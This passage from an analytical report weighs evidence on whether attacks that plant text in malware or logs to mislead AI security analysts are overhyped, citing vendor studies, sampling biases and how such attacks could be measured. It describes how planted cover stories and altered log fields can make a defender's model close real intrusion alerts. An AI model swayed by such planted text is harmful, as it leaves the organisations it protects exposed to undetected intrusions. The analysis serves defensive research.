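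The case that these attacks are becoming more sophisticated is stronger than the case that they are becoming more common. A total of 84 samples over 19 months doesn't show whether the monthly count is rising. Planted text may also add little to malware that, like MANTLEMAZE, can disable the EDR software.

### What Unit 42 counted

Unit 42's August 2026 study is the main evidence for calling AI malware overhyped. Its researchers collected 405 files from public repositories, published research and Palo Alto Networks' own malware analysis service, then searched the records of customers' computers for each file. They found 12, or 3%, and the company's software had raised an alert on every one.

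Unit 42 sorts the other 97% into three groups. The largest is code that people published to demonstrate a technique, such as ransomware with a payment address that can't deliver money to anyone. Another is files that security teams submitted to test their own defenses. The third is ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it.

The study is good evidence that less AI malware reaches victims than public collections suggest. It is much weaker evidence about planted text.

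Unit 42 included any file that involved AI in its code, delivery or branding, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Eight of the 12 files on its list are versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably used a language model to write some of the code. Unit 42 had no separate category for text aimed at a defender's model, and it reports no such text in any of the 12 files.

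A bigger problem is that the endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025 and end before Hades, Gaslight and GuardBreaker appeared. The study doesn't break down the 405 files by date, but any file created after June 2025 couldn't appear in those records. The 3% may therefore be too low even for AI malware in general.

The search also looked for exact copies, because Unit 42 identified each file by its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. An attacker who sends each victim a slightly different file would appear in the records only if researchers had collected the same version.

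A count of files also does not show how many organisations they reached. One of the 12 files, a fake recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts.

Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how criminals write malware but not how it runs, so existing defenses still catch it. EDR software can likewise still block a script that contains planted text. The conclusion is less reassuring where the EDR software only raises an alert and a language model decides whether the alert matters.

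### A year of cases at Sophos

Sophos's evidence is more recent and comes from real investigations. *Fake AI, real malware* reviews a year of cases from the company's managed detection and response service, whose staff monitor customers' systems. Of the 86 cases tagged for AI between July 2025 and June 2026, Sophos confirmed 34 as attacks. Another 25 were harmless AI programming tools that had set off alerts, and 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. Sophos added four cases that its analysts had found in other ways.

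| What the 38 cases involved | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fake AI software, mostly installers | 30 |
| Malicious packages for AI developers | 2 |
| Other abuse of AI brands, apparently phishing and similar lures | 3 |
| Attackers using AI to write or test their tools | 3 |

Sophos puts 35 of the 38 cases in a category called "malicious targeting of AI". The category mostly covers criminals who trade on well-known names, rather than intruders attacking AI systems, as the label could easily suggest. Anthropic's Claude was the name used in 26 of the cases. Sophos doesn't describe any case in which an intruder tried to mislead a defensive model.

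That is fairly good evidence that planted text was rare in the scripts Sophos's analysts read. They report that comments of any kind are unusual in scrambled malicious PowerShell, so a comment addressed to an AI would have stood out. It is weaker evidence about text in logs, because nobody would have tagged a case where the planted text worked and no one looked at the alert again.

Sophos also warns that its cases are already a few months old, which is a long time in this field, and expects attackers to use AI more as it becomes more capable. Its broader AI security report (Sophos, 2026) describes the evidence for entirely new kinds of attack as "limited rather than absent".

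The review also shows that a simple count can be unreliable, since about 60% of the tagged cases were not attacks. A vendor that searched its customers' logs for sentences addressed to an AI would probably also get many false matches, so someone would have to read the matches before the vendor published a total.

### Biases in the evidence

Public repositories contain many researchers' experiments, which inflate the count of attempted attacks and are often impossible to tell from real ones. Check Point Research, for example, could only speculate about why Skynet, the half-finished sample from June 2025, included planted text. But repositories also miss every attack that nobody uploads.

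Some counts also treat attempts as successes, as the OECD's entry on Gaslight does.

Security companies have money at stake, but they can benefit from either alarm or reassurance. ESET follows its warning about planted text with a recommendation to consider managed detection services, which it sells. Unit 42's reassuring conclusion also helps its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, because Unit 42 reports that the company's existing products blocked every sample headed for a customer. Check Point called AI evasion the next frontier of malware even though the planted text had failed against the OpenAI models its researchers tried, and a prediction like that attracts attention whether or not it comes true.

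Companies that sell AI analysts have a different conflict of interest. They hold the best evidence, including the alerts their agents closed, but would gain little from announcing that an intruder had fooled one of those agents, so the lack of such announcements is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. They have disclosed some evidence, though. Cloudflare published the attempts against its own systems, and a Microsoft researcher presented tests in which changing one field altered an agent's verdict.

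Academic researchers have their own bias, because an attack that works is easier to publish than one that fails.

The hardest bias to correct is that successful attacks tend to go unrecorded. *LLMs in the Security Operations Center* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a model that mistakes a real intrusion for a backup job. A tired analyst hears that the AI has cleared the alert and never opens the case.

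Suppose 1,000 alerts contain planted text, and the text misleads the model in 100 of them. The model reports the text in half of the other 900, and the SOC later discovers two of the model's 100 mistakes. The SOC's records would then contain 452 attempts, two of them successful. That is a success rate of 0.4%, when the true rate was 10%.

In the same example, the SOC would miss 98% of the successes but still see almost half of the attempts, because failed attempts leave traces. If intruders were attempting this on a large scale, SOCs with capable models should be finding many failures. The small number of reported attempts is therefore evidence that attempts are uncommon, at least where somebody is looking, but the lack of reported successes proves very little.

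Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a vendor's blog post, repeats an argument from the news site CyberScoop that defenders can catch hidden attacks if their agents explain their decisions. Explanations would help if they mentioned the planted text, but in the Microsoft tests, the agent's explanation could seem sound even when its verdict was wrong.

### Should anyone count attempts or harm?

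The threat looks more serious to people who count attempts than to people who count harm. Criminals and two state-linked groups have already tried to mislead defenders' models with planted text, but there is no confirmed case of an intrusion succeeding because of it.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as harm. David Bianco of Cisco Talos counts the delay caused by a model's refusal as harm, but intruders don't cause every refusal. Talos evaluated 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced blocked answers. A SOC therefore needs to know how often its model normally fails to answer before blaming an intruder for a refusal.

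Finding out whether AI in malware does anything takes much more work than finding it there, according to the notes to *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode about this research. To test whether planted text had an effect, investigators could give the model the original evidence several times with the text and several times without it. If the model closed the alert only when the text was there, and the intruder then stole data, a reasonable sceptic should accept that the text had contributed to the harm. A few such cases from different companies would show that the first was not a fluke.

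Someone who suspects many hidden successes should be willing to change their mind if vendors reopened a large random sample of closed alerts and found none. If reviewers found no planted text in 3,000 alerts, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one closed alert in 1,000 contained any. At an enterprise that closed 3,000 alerts a day, that rate would still allow up to three such alerts a day. Ruling out occasional attacks would take a much larger sample, and reviewers would have to check the claims in each alert to catch cover stories.

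### Files or telemetry?

The figures from Talos and Unit 42 describe files. Fetterman's toolkit can find samples with up to 24 filters, but they all search information about files, so it doesn't count instructions in web requests or failed logins. Many of the researchers who sound most concerned about SOC agents work on logs. Someone who reads only the malware reports will conclude that intruders have begun to target defensive models but have achieved little, whereas the log studies describe an attack that often works in tests and that hardly anyone is looking for.

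In a DEF CON poster published by AI Village, Seymour aims to separate realistic effects on SOC agents from theoretical ones. Such work can show which log fields are dangerous but not whether intruders use them.

The best evidence would come from a large SIEM vendor searching its customers' logs. If the vendor found the same sentences addressed to an AI in many of those logs, and traced the sentences to known criminals rather than researchers, people who call the threat overhyped should take attacks through telemetry much more seriously. If it found almost none over a year, people who expect growth should accept that intruders still prefer files. A search for sentences that mention AI would miss cover stories, so the vendor would also need to check a sample of entries that claim someone approved the activity.

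### Present or future autonomy

Unit 42 and Recorded Future describe what attackers have done so far, whereas SentinelLABS and ESET mainly predict what attackers will do as defenders rely more on models. A low count of attacks in 2025 can't disprove a forecast about 2027. But nobody can disprove a forecast that has no date, so those who expect growth should say how much and by when.

Much of the disagreement is about whether SOCs will let models close alerts and change the network without review. Perhaps one in ten already allows this. If that share rose to half and planted text stayed as rare as it is today, the prediction that attackers follow defenders' technology would look much weaker. The threat would be hard to call overhyped if planted text became more common as the share rose, and intruders began writing it for particular vendors' agents.

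Defenders could also make the forecast wrong by acting on it. ESET recommends having several models and human experts check each verdict, and tianpan.co recommends that models narrow down the possibilities for an analyst rather than decide. If most SOCs follow this advice, intruders will have less to gain, and attempts may stay rare because people took the warnings seriously. To find out whether that happened or the threat was never serious, researchers would need to compare records from the same months for SOCs that let their models act alone and SOCs that don't.
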